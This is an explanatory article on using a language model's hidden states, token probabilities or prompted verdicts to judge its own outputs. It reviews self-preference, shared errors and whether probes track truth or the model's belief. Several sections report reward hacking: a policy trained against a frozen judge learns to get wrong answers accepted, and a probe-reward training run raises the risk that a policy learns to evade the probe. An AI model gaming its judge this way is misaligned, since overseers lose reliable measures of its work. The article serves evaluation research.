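# Risks of using a model's own internal representations as the judge of its outputs

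## How a model can be used to judge its own outputs

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers also use these models to grade text, and the grader is often the same model that wrote it. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, gives an example in which a model calculates 14 × 14 as 197 instead of 196. When asked in a separate prompt whether it believes the answer is correct, the same model assigns a probability of 0.86 to "Yes".

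The generator is the model that produces the output. The judge is whatever assigns the score, in this case the generator again under a second prompt. Showing that both went wrong requires a reference label, which is an independent standard such as an answer key, a unit test (a short program that checks whether code behaves as it should) or a panel of human raters. Self-judging means scoring in which the judge draws on the generator's own weights, internal activations or token probabilities. It is attractive mostly because reading a score from computations the model performs anyway takes very few extra resources. For code, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) point out in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* that running tests requires a working environment and a test suite, and that long reasoning about a program takes many extra tokens.

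If x is the question, y the output, r(x, y) the judge's score and o(x, y) the output's true quality, then the judge's error is r(x, y) − o(x, y). If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, Lu's example has r = 0.86, o = 0 and an error of 0.86. Wahi (2026) warns in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that this kind of subtraction is meaningful only when both numbers are on the same scale, and that true quality is an idealisation nobody observes directly. The reference label stands in for true quality, but imperfectly, since a program can pass every test and still fail in a way the tests don't check.

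### What a judge can read

For every token of text, the network computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, at each of its layers. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 5,376 numbers. Since every layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, the hidden state at the end of an answer can carry information about the question and the answer together. A final step converts the last layer's hidden state into token probabilities, one for each possible next token. The generator then either samples from those probabilities or takes the most probable token each time (greedy decoding).

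A hidden state comes with no key to what its numbers mean. To get a score out of it, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the vector. The usual form is

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w and b are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and the sigmoid function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives the standard reason for keeping the classifier this simple: a linear probe can read what the state encodes, whereas a more powerful one might learn the task for itself.

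### Three kinds of self-judging

The most direct kind is the prompted verdict. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question together with the model's own proposed answer, and asked whether that answer was (A) True or (B) False. They took the score from the probabilities of the two options and called it P(True). Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, compute it as

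P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

so that probability on any other token drops out. One can also skip the token probabilities and simply ask the model to state its confidence, for instance as a number from 0 to 100.

A system can compute a confidence score without a second prompt by recording the probability of each token the model chooses and adding up the logarithms. Longer answers collect more negative terms, so a common variant divides the sum by the number of tokens. The weakness of this score is that it comes from the same process that chose the answer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) points out that under greedy decoding the chosen answer is by definition the one with the highest confidence, so the score gives no reason to prefer another. The score is still useful for comparing questions, since it can be lower on some than on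 others.

Agreement scores are of the same kind. The generator answers the question several times, and the score measures how similar the answers are. A generator that makes the same mistake every time will score very well. Some agreement measures also give only one score per question. EigenScore, which Campos and colleagues use, measures how spread out the hidden states of several candidate programs are, so it cannot rank the candidates for a single problem.

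The third kind is a readout from hidden states, normally through a probe. What the probe can detect depends on whether it uses hidden states from before or after the model writes its answer. *HARISSA* (2026) reports that on medical exam questions, the probe's AUC (or AUROC) was 0.63 before the answer and 0.83 after it. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The earlier state reflects only the question, so a probe there can do little more than estimate how hard the question is for this model.

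The three kinds of signal do not seem to measure the same thing. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared them in five small Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions. Stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.086 with the other signals. Its scores also varied with how the model was asked, and the highest correlation between any two of the three ways of asking was 0.25. The probes and the agreement scores matched moderately well, but some of that match comes from the design, because Ghosh and colleagues had trained the probes to predict agreement among sampled answers rather than correctness.

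### Grading the judge

AUC measures how well a judge ranks outputs, but it doesn't show where to set the threshold for accepting them. Setting that threshold requires the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer about 7,200 trivia questions and then check its own answers. It answered 75.5% correctly. When checking, it accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers were therefore right, a fairly small gain over the 75.5% without a check. The model's stated confidence on the same questions had an AUC of 0.74, which might have looked reassuring on its own.

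The model was better at identifying wrong answers that it had not written. Its score on a standard index of sensitivity, where 0 means no discrimination, was 1.67 for its own answers, 2.57 for plausible wrong answers that the researchers supplied, and 5.08 for unrelated ones. This pattern suggests that plausibility explains much of the difference, and a model's own mistakes are presumably the most plausible to it. Kadavath and colleagues reported a similar result in 2022, when they found that answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to grade.

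Judges are harder to compare when each model grades its own answers. Kapikiran and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 42% of a set of medical questions correctly and the much smaller Ministral-3-3B only 20%, yet P(True) had nearly the same AUC for both (0.64 and 0.65) when each model graded its own answers. They conclude that a model need not be very capable to assess itself. That may be so, but the smaller model's errors may just have been easier to spot.

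### How closely generator and judge are related

Relatedness is the amount that generator and judge share. Starting from the closest arrangement:

1. Same context. The judge gives its score inside the conversation that produced the output, with access to the hidden states the generator computed along the way.
2. Same weights in a fresh context. The judge receives the finished text in a new prompt and processes it from the start.
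3. Frozen earlier copy. Training changes the generator while the judge keeps older weights. *Features as Rewards* (2026) has an arrangement of this sort, in which probes on the original model's hidden states supply the reward for training it to fix its own factual errors.
4. Same family. The two models differ in size or version but share an architecture and much of their training data.
5. A model trained on the other's outputs.
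6. A separately trained model, usually from another developer.

The evidence on how much a fresh context helps is mixed. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models often rate their own code and actions more leniently inside the conversation that produced them. But in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), models judging an answer straight after writing it passed answers at much the same rate as when they served as external judges with the reasoning in view. These results can both hold, because a judge's pass rate can stay the same while it gets worse at telling good answers from bad. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs and scored reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a fresh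 session scored 28.6%, against 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly different from the fresh review. Because the errors were planted, the experiment also cannot show whether a fresh session helps a model find errors it made itself.

The order of the scale is also partly a convention. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained small "student" models on text from a larger generator and measured how much a judge related to that generator favoured the student. Their score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its related judge exceeds its average across the two judges compared. For the pairing of GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5, the score was 23.6% when generator and judge were the same model, and 19.3% to 22.3% when the generator had itself learned from the judge's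 outputs. Within a family, it was 8.9% for models of the same series and 2.8% for models of different series. On this measure, training on another model's outputs created a closer tie than family membership did in this pairing. Even using the same model as generator and judge does not guarantee a bias, since the score in that case was −0.1% for GPT-4o with Llama 3.3.

### Measuring, selecting and training

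A judge's score has three main uses, and the same error can be harmless in one and very harmful in another. The mildest use is measurement, where people average the score r over many outputs to estimate how good a model is. In best-of-n selection, the generator writes n outputs for one question and the system returns the one with the highest score. In training, the scores are used to change the generator itself.

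Wahi notes that an error of constant size leaves selection unharmed. If r = o + c for every output, the ranking by r is the ranking by o. Trouble comes from errors that favour particular outputs, and they need not be common. In one of Wahi's worked examples a generator has five possible outputs:

| Output | Probability | True quality o | Judge's score r |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
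| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

As a measuring instrument this judge looks excellent. The generator's average true quality is 0.31 and the judge's average score is 0.30. The bad mistake concerns output e, which turns up once in 200 samples. Under best-of-n, the chance that an output wins is Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the total probability of all outputs scoring no higher than it and G the total for those scoring strictly lower. This gives:

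| n | Average judge's score | Average true quality | Share of e among returned outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 4% |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 27% |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 72% |

Selection greatly improves quality up to about eight samples. With more samples, the judge's score keeps rising but quality collapses, because a larger pool is more likely to contain e, the rare output that the judge overrates. This requires no deliberate search for e, since the procedure returns whichever output scores highest. Wahi also describes a second judge, which gives 0.90 to the worthless but common output a. Selecting with that judge lowers quality from the start, but even a small check against reference labels would expose the error, because the judge's average score is 0.75 and the true average is 0.31.

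Using the judge in training gives its judgments a lasting effect, because training changes the generator's weights. In reinforcement learning, the generator, called the policy, writes outputs, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. In preference training, the judge picks the better of two outputs, and the update raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. An error that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change which of two outputs wins, and it also cancels in the many reinforcement learning methods that compare each score with the average for its group. An error that favours particular outputs does not cancel, so training can make a previously rare output the policy's usual answer.

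*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) describes a case of reward hacking, in which a policy raises the judge's score without raising the quality the score is meant to measure. Wang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on school mathematics problems, using as the judge a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family whose weights stayed fixed. The judge saw no reference answers. Wang set the threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of right answers, and it also accepted 22% of wrong ones. Between steps 101 and 150, it accepted 54% of wrong answers. The policy's accuracy on held-out problems was 0.61 both at the start and after 150 steps. One answer that the judge accepted, with a score of 0.82, is correct until the last step, where it adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

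Wang's judge was frozen, so r stayed the same and only the policy's outputs moved, towards places where r − o was large. A policy that trains on its own current scores faces a further danger, because each update to its weights can also change r. Two other faults can occur without training. A judge may show self-preference, scoring its own outputs above equally good ones from other sources. A judge that treats every source alike may still miss the particular mistakes its generator makes, which are then shared errors, like the endorsed 197. Subtracting a fixed amount from every self-score might correct self-preference, but it would not correct shared errors, because right and wrong answers would drop by the same amount.

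## Reading a score from hidden states

A probe gets its standard of quality from labels. Researchers collect outputs from a model and have an expensive reference, often a stronger model, mark each one as good or bad. They then run the same outputs through a network, record its hidden states, and fit the probe to predict the marks from those states. The trained probe can score new outputs without the reference, and the probability it computes is the judge's score.

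Fitting the linear probe p = sigmoid(w · h + b) means choosing w and b so that

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

is as small as possible on average, where y is 1 for outputs the reference marked good and 0 for the rest. A bad output adds 2.3 to the loss if the probe gives it p = 0.9, but only 0.1 if p = 0.1. The loss depends only on agreement with the reference, so a probe also picks up any mistake the reference makes consistently. Whether the score follows the truth or just the model's own beliefs is a further question.

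Since a linear probe takes a single vector, the simplest solutions are to use the last token's hidden state or to average over all the tokens. An attention-based probe instead learns which tokens matter. From each token's hidden state it computes two shorter vectors, a key k and a value v. It then compares every key with a learned query q:

aₜ = exp(q · kₜ / √d) / Σₛ exp(q · kₛ / √d)

p = sigmoid(w · Σₜ aₜvₜ + b)

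Here d is the length of a key, and the weights aₜ add up to 1. If the error in a sentence is a wrong date, the probe can put most of its weight on the date, whereas an average would weight every token equally.

### The case for internal readouts

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, built a very simple judge of this kind, called SWIFT. It reads the hidden states that the generator computes while writing, at every layer and every token. A linear function turns them into a reward rₜ for each token and, after a sigmoid, a weight gₜ between 0 and 1. The score for the whole answer is the weighted average

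R = Σₜ gₜrₜ / Σₜ gₜ

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters. The reward models it was compared with, which are separate networks trained to score text, have roughly 7 to 13 billion. Llama solved 47.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems with one attempt each. When SWIFT picked the best of 64 attempts, Llama's score rose to 62.6%, compared with 53.4% when the best reward model picked.

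SWIFT had an advantage in that comparison because Guo and colleagues had trained it on the same generator's answers to the same kind of problem, with labels from an answer key. They also fine-tuned one rival on such answers. Averaged over three generators and three pool sizes, the fine-tuned rival reached 51.1% on the competition problems and SWIFT reached 57.5%. On easier school mathematics the two were nearly level, at 88.4% and 89.0%. A version of SWIFT that read only the raw scores behind the token probabilities averaged 52.8% on the competition problems, so the hidden states seem to contain useful information that those scores lack.

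A larger claim is that a model's hidden states contain judgments that its output doesn't express. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by reading the same networks in three ways. The task was to decide whether an answer to a science question met a given criterion, and OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the reference verdicts. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages F1 over the two possible verdicts.

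| Size of Qwen3 model | Written verdict | Yes/No token probabilities | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The probe on the smallest model beat the written verdicts of the largest. But the probes were trained on GPT-4o's labels and the written judges were not, so the table mixes the benefit of reading hidden states with the benefit of that training. Xie and colleagues partly separated the two by fine-tuning the models to write GPT-4o's verdicts. The 1.7-billion-parameter model then reached 0.708 on the science questions, still well short of its probe. On a second, more general dataset, scored by weighted accuracy, its written verdicts rose from 0.518 to 0.902, above the probe's 0.875. Some of the probes' apparent access to unspoken knowledge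 therefore probably comes from training on GPT-4o's labels.

The argument from efficiency is easier to make, because a probe needs one pass through the network and no generated text. Xie and colleagues trained a policy using the 1.7-billion-parameter probe as the reward, and the policy's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. When the reward came instead from an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts, the policy reached 0.594 and the judging took 10.7 times as long.

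Probes can also score each token or claim, whereas a written verdict usually covers the whole answer. This finer scoring helps when a long answer is mostly right.

### Probes as a training reward

*Features as Rewards*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses this density to reduce hallucinations, which are claims a model makes without factual support. Goodfire had the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-12B-IT write long answers to about 21,000 factual prompts. Google's more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro then picked out the checkable claims and checked each one twice on the web. A label counted only if the two checks agreed. Of almost 5 million claims, 23% were unsupported. Gemma then tried to repair these, and Gemini graded the repairs.

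From these labels Goodfire trained four probes:

- The localisation probe predicts whether each token belongs to the same claim as the token before it, which divides the text into claims. It is a small four-layer transformer that reads Gemma's layer 20.
- The classification probe reads layers 20 and 30 across a whole claim and estimates the probability that the claim is unsupported. Its AUC was 0.94 on held-out claims.
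- The correction probe scores repairs that replace a claim with a new one. It distinguishes five outcomes, and the reward is the probability of the outcome "fixed".
- The retraction probe scores repairs that withdraw a claim without replacing it.

The classification, correction and retraction probes are attention-based. During training, whenever the classification probe gave a claim a probability of 0.7 or more, the policy received a new prompt about that claim. The policy chose whether to maintain, correct or retract the claim and wrote a short continuation to match. The correction or retraction probe then scored the result.

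During training, these two reward probes read activations from the frozen original Gemma on each repair, not from the policy itself. The policy could therefore raise its reward only by writing different text.

After 360 training steps, and with the probes choosing among 32 candidate repairs for each flagged claim, hallucinations fell by 58%. Goodfire divides this into parts of 10, 35 and 13 percentage points. The parts are easier to follow as counts, which the paper's detailed results allow one to work out:

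| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Part of the 58-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy, no repairs inserted | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained policy, repairs inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 |
| After allowing for the effect of the repairs themselves | 7.4 | 13 |

Part of the drop in unsupported claims comes from a change in the policy's ordinary writing. The largest part comes from leaving the repairs in the text, because once an answer contains a few admissions of error, the model makes fewer unsupported claims in the rest of it. It also makes fewer claims in total, about 59 per answer instead of 64.

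The last part is a net figure. Repairs resolved about 3.1 unsupported claims per answer, more by retraction than by correction. But the classification probe also raised about 0.9 false alarms per answer, and the trained policy changed or withdrew the correct claim almost every time. The original Gemma kept the correct claim in roughly 30% to 45% of such cases. The policy probably differed because the reward rules gave credit only for corrections and retractions.

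Much of the 58% drop in hallucinations doesn't depend on the reward probes. Using the detection probes and inserting repairs, without any training, reduced hallucinations by about 31%. When Goodfire fine-tuned Gemma directly on the graded repairs, without reinforcement learning, hallucinations fell by 39% in a single run. So the probe reward appears to have contributed something, but much less than the full 58%.

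A cleaner test of the probes did not train the generator. The original Gemma wrote 256 repairs for every flagged claim. The pair of reward probes chose one repair from this pool, and Gemma separately chose one by grading each repair in writing from 1 to 10. A single repair, with no selection, resolved the problem about 17% of the time. Choosing by Gemma's written grades raised this to about 22%, and choosing by the probes raised it to about 34%. Goodfire describes the probes' lead as nearly 15 percentage points, although the rates in its detailed results put it closer to 13. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on the written grades hallucinated more than before. Goodfire attributed this to the judge's poor discrimination, but did not repeat the experiment with the final method.

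Goodfire concludes that Gemma represents a good ordering of the repairs internally but cannot express it when asked. That is plausible, but the probes were trained on almost 630,000 graded repairs, while the written judge had no such training. Fine-tuning results from Xie and colleagues suggest that training on labels can by itself close part of a gap like this.

### What the Goodfire results leave open

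Gemini labeled the data for the probes and graded the final results, using the same prompts and search tools for both. If Gemini consistently accepts some kind of false correction, the probes will learn to reward it, the policy will learn to write it, and the evaluation will count it as a success. Goodfire provided some reassurance by checking more than 500 examples by hand against independent web searches, but it did not publish how often the checkers disagreed with Gemini.

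The reward also depended on written judgments from the original Gemma, which assessed whether each repair was readable, which action it took and whether it was specific enough. An unreadable repair earned −0.2 and a vague one earned 0, whatever the probe's score would have been. These checks may have blocked some easy ways of getting a high probe score with bad text. The experiment therefore shows that probes and written checks work together, but not how well the probes would have worked without the checks.

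Using a probe-based reward saves money, but less than it first appears. Goodfire estimated that using Gemini with web search as the judge for the first 300 training steps would have cost at least $344,064, compared with $3,818 for the probe-based reward. The second figure excludes the cost of the labels. To produce them, Gemini checked the claims twice in batches of ten and graded about 660,000 repairs, for a total of about 1.65 million requests. At the 3.5 cents per request that Goodfire assumed, the labels would have cost around $58,000. Including them makes the method five or six times cheaper for one training run, rather than about ninety times, though later runs could reuse the probes.

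It is also uncertain how long a frozen probe remains a good judge. Goodfire found that in this case the policy learned the intended behaviour more easily than it learned to evade the probe, but says that further optimisation might change this. Training against a readout of the policy's live activations adds another risk, because the activations can change while the behaviour stays the same. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses a probe to reward a model for generating tasks, and freezes the network the probe reads so that the reward depends on the generated task and not on the policy's changing hidden states. The policy can still find text that the probe overrates, which is how the frozen judge in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* failed.

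After training, Goodfire's reward probes worked as well on the policy's own activations as on the original model's. With either source, the repairs they selected resolved about 55% of the correctly flagged claims. This is only weak evidence that the probes are robust, because Goodfire had penalised the policy for drifting from a reference model, and the two models' token probabilities remained very close. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which models trained by reinforcement learning had activations almost identical to those of the models they started from. Probes fitted before the training lost at most 0.002 in AUC. The paper does not treat this as evidence that probes survive change, because the models had barely changed.

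### Probes on a separate model

A probe can read the hidden states of a different model from the one that generated the output. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, call their approach "Representation-as-a-Judge" and their system INSPECTOR. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered mathematics and science questions, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including logic, factuality and fluency. Smaller models then processed each answer inside an evaluation prompt, and INSPECTOR predicted DeepSeek-V3's scores from their hidden states. Averaging the hidden states over all tokens and fitting a logistic probe usually worked best.

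A probe on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 predicted the exact score for the logic of answers to competition mathematics problems with an F1 of 59%. The same model's written scores had an F1 of 15%, below the 20% or so expected from guessing among five equally common scores. When the task was only to separate high scores (4 and 5) from low ones, the probe reached 84% and the written scores 51%. When the probes were used to select training data for another model, the results were comparable to those from DeepSeek's own selection.

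The individual percentages are somewhat uncertain because INSPECTOR's datasets were very small. The researchers kept equal numbers of answers at each score, so the rarest score limited the size of each dataset. The test set had 98 answers for logic in competition mathematics and only 17 for fluency in school mathematics.

The probes also transferred poorly. The Qwen3 probes had F1 scores between 24% and 63% at separating high from low when trained on one of the two mathematics datasets and tested on the other, compared with 72% to 93% when trained and tested on the same dataset. A judge that called every answer low would get about 45%, and half of the transferred probes did no better. The paper's results don't support its description of the transferred scores as comparable to the original ones. It seems more likely that the probes had learned features of a particular dataset along with any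 general signal of quality.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, start from a network already adapted to judging. They first fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 95,000 pairs of responses, teaching them to score the preferred response above the rejected one, and then froze the weights. From six layers they took the hidden state at the end of the response and the average over the response's tokens. For the 4-billion-parameter model this gives a vector z of 30,720 numbers. Five linear probes read it in parallel, for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context:

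sₖ = 1 + 4 · sigmoid(wₖ · z + bₖ)

The formula keeps each score between 1 and 5, and the final score is the average of the five scores. Each label is the average of scores from two large models, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash. INSPECTOR needs a separate prompt and pass for each quality, while ProbeRM gets all five scores from one pass.

On four tests of ranking better responses above worse ones, ProbeRM averaged 66.0% with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 68.1% with the 8-billion-parameter one. The same models averaged 39.6% and 57.2% when prompted to judge in writing. Across the tests, ProbeRM was 17.5 times faster at the smaller size and 20.7 times faster at the larger than AutoRubric, a judge that applies written criteria. It was faster than ordinary reward models, which also generate no text, only at the smaller size.

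The preliminary fine-tuning mattered little. Probes on the original Qwen3 models still averaged 64.7% and 66.0%, whereas the fine-tuned models without probes averaged 61.3% and 62.5%. Most of the useful information was therefore already in the general-purpose models, and probes trained on suitable labels could extract it. Replacing the five probes with one that predicted the average score lowered performance by 0.2 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger, so the main benefit of having five is that users can see why a response scored badly.

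One of the four tests used human labels, which are better evidence of quality than agreement with another language model. Teachers had chosen the better response in 1,000 pairs from real educational applications. ProbeRM agreed with them 61.5% and 64.4% of the time. Both figures are higher than the 60.1% reached by the best of the other judges tested, but not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

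Wang and colleagues also tested whether each probe responds to the quality it is meant to measure. They had DeepSeek damage each of 200 good responses in five ways, and people checked the edits. The probe for the damaged quality always showed the largest average drop, but damaging clarity lowered the clarity score by 0.93 points, while damaging accuracy lowered the accuracy score by only 0.15. The edits may not have been equally severe. Still, because the final score is a plain average, a clear response with a factual error could easily outrank a correct but badly written one.

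## Whether the internal signal tracks truth or the model's own belief

A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones may be detecting whether an answer is true, or only whether the model believes it. "Belief" here means a tendency to endorse an answer, not necessarily belief in the human sense. Ordinary test data rarely shows which one the probe detects, because a model is usually more likely to endorse its right answers than its wrong ones. The difference matters when the model endorses its own mistake, which a probe for truth could catch but a probe for belief would miss.

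### Separating correctness from endorsement

Lu, whose work supplied the example of 14 × 14 = 197, designed an experiment to tell the two apart. It used four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on numerical mathematics problems and on questions about which actor played a given film character. Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept the questions that a model had answered both rightly and wrongly, drew one answer of each kind, and asked the model in a separate prompt whether it believed the answer was correct. A pair stayed in the sample only if both verdicts were confident, meaning a probability of "Yes" of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. The mathematics answers of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 then fell into four groups:

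| Group | Answer | Model's verdict | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Endorsed | 2,139 |
| B | Right | Rejected | 168 |
| C | Wrong | Endorsed | 1,719 |
| D | Wrong | Rejected | 588 |

The answer 197 belongs in group C. For every answer, Lu recorded the hidden state at the last token, before the model saw the judgement prompt, and averaged the states within each group. With μ for the group averages, three directions follow:

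W_mix = μA − μD

W_meta = [(μA − μB) + (μC − μD)] / 2

W_truth = [(μA − μC) + (μB − μD)] / 2

W_meta compares endorsed answers with rejected ones while holding correctness fixed, and W_truth compares right answers with wrong ones while holding the verdict fixed. W_mix lets both change together and equals W_meta + W_truth. The score along a direction W is W · h, the same dot product that a linear probe uses.

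A made-up example shows how such a mixture can mislead. Suppose a right answer shifts the hidden state by +1 along one axis and a wrong answer by −1, while endorsement shifts it by +2 along a second axis and rejection by −2. W_mix is then (2, 4), and groups A, B, C and D score 10, −6, 6 and −10. If the model endorses 90% of its right answers and rejects 90% of its wrong ones, W_mix has an AUC of 0.99 for correctness, but it still scores every wrong but endorsed answer (C) above every right but rejected one (B). A high AUC on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence about cases where correctness and endorsement conflict, and these have to be tested separately.

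### What the probes follow when the two conflict

Lu's simplest test used an ordinary probe, calculated as the average state for right answers minus the average state for wrong ones, with no information about the model's verdicts. Lu fitted this probe and the two separated directions on one subject and tested them on conflicts in the other. The figures below are averages over the middle and later layers. The third column gives the probability that the ordinary probe scores a wrong but endorsed answer above a right but rejected one. This probability would be below 0.5 if the probe tracked truth.

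| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Ordinary probe prefers the wrong but endorsed answer | AUC of W_meta for endorsement | AUC of W_truth for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths → films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → maths | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths → films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → maths | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
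| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths → films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → maths | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths → films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films → maths | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The ordinary probe agreed with the model's verdict in all eight tests, although its labels recorded only correctness. W_truth did no better, with every AUC below 0.5. In most rows the last two columns add up to about 1, as would happen if W_truth and W_meta ranked the answers in much the same way.

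The hidden states still seem to contain some information about truth that transfers between subjects. In a further analysis, Lu used all four groups and compared answers to the same question. Scores along W_truth rose with correctness, but they rose more with endorsement in every test, so endorsement outweighs correctness when the two disagree.

Within a single subject, W_truth did nearly as badly, with one exception. On Llama's mathematics answers, it ranked correct answers the model rejected above wrong answers it endorsed with an AUC of 0.693. The same direction had an AUC of only 0.222 on film questions, so a correctness signal that is usable in one subject can be misleading in another.

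Lu tested other explanations for this pattern. W_meta still outperformed W_truth in all eight tests after adjusting for answer length and the probability of the answer's tokens, so the pattern is not just a preference for fluent answers. Shuffled labels and random directions did not reproduce it. Lu also applied the directions to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. In all 16 of these tests, W_meta predicted endorsement better than chance and W_truth scored below 0.5 for predicting correctness.

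The main weakness of Lu's study is its choice of data. Lu studied confident verdicts on questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. This excludes questions the model always gets wrong and gives no estimate of how common conflicts are in normal use. The directions are also simple differences between averages. The SWIFT and Goodfire probes learned from many labelled examples of the task they were meant to score, and such training may find a correctness signal that Lu's method misses. The Llama exception makes this fairly plausible and suggests that such a probe should be retested on conflicts whenever the subject changes.

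### Belief and the stated verdict

Lu measured belief by a Yes or No answer, which can fail to reflect what the network has computed. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whether 1,200 conclusions, half of them invalid, followed from their premises. The model answered "Yes" every time, yet a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964 on forms of argument it had not been trained on.

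Most of that information was available without a probe. The gap between the model's raw scores for "Yes" and "No" was larger for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.887, but the model was so biased towards "Yes" that it never answered "No". Moving the threshold alone raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's lead over the raw scores shrank to 0.008. A probe can therefore be much more accurate than a model's stated answers while adding little to its raw scores.

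Biases of this kind affect the size of Lu's groups. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 75% of its wrong answers in the sample. Qwen2.5-14B endorsed only 11% of its wrong answers but rejected 55% of its right ones. A bias towards "Yes" can't fully explain Lu's result, though, because the directions behaved similarly in both models.

Evidence from conversations also suggests that the signal tracks the model's belief, or at least its commitment. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a probe fitted to the first turn of a dialogue and then frozen. After the user's next message, the probe's reading on Qwen2.5-7B moved with the answer the model kept.

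Other results suggest that a network can represent truth and endorsement separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that the direction separating falsehoods believed in a past era from other falsehoods was nearly at right angles to a truth probe. However, the endorsement in that study belongs to a role the model is playing, so it differs from the model's verdict on its own answer. According to the paper, the truth probe may also track coherence or likelihood.

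Even where probes outperform written verdicts, their mistakes can look like beliefs. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge fixed claims and found that pairs of probes jointly accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of written outputs. The rate was lower because the probes were more accurate. But the probes often made an error that resembles a coherent false belief, accepting a statement such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and rejecting its true counterpart, so a check for contradictions would not catch it. Training on both statements of each pair probably encouraged this consistency.

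### Whether a model's own states contain private information

A readout of the model's belief might still be useful if it contained information that no other model could supply. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2). For each model, they trained one probe to predict its success from its own hidden states and others to predict it from the hidden states of outside models. All the probes used hidden states from the end of the question, before any answer was generated. The *premium gap* is the AUC of the self-probe minus the AUC of the best outside probe.

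On full test sets, there was no consistent gap between how well a model's own states and outside states predicted its success. Gemma's states predicted Gemma's success a little better than outside states did on factual questions, but they were also the best outside source for predicting other models' success in most of the factual comparisons. They seem to have been better representations in general, with no special connection to Gemma's own performance.

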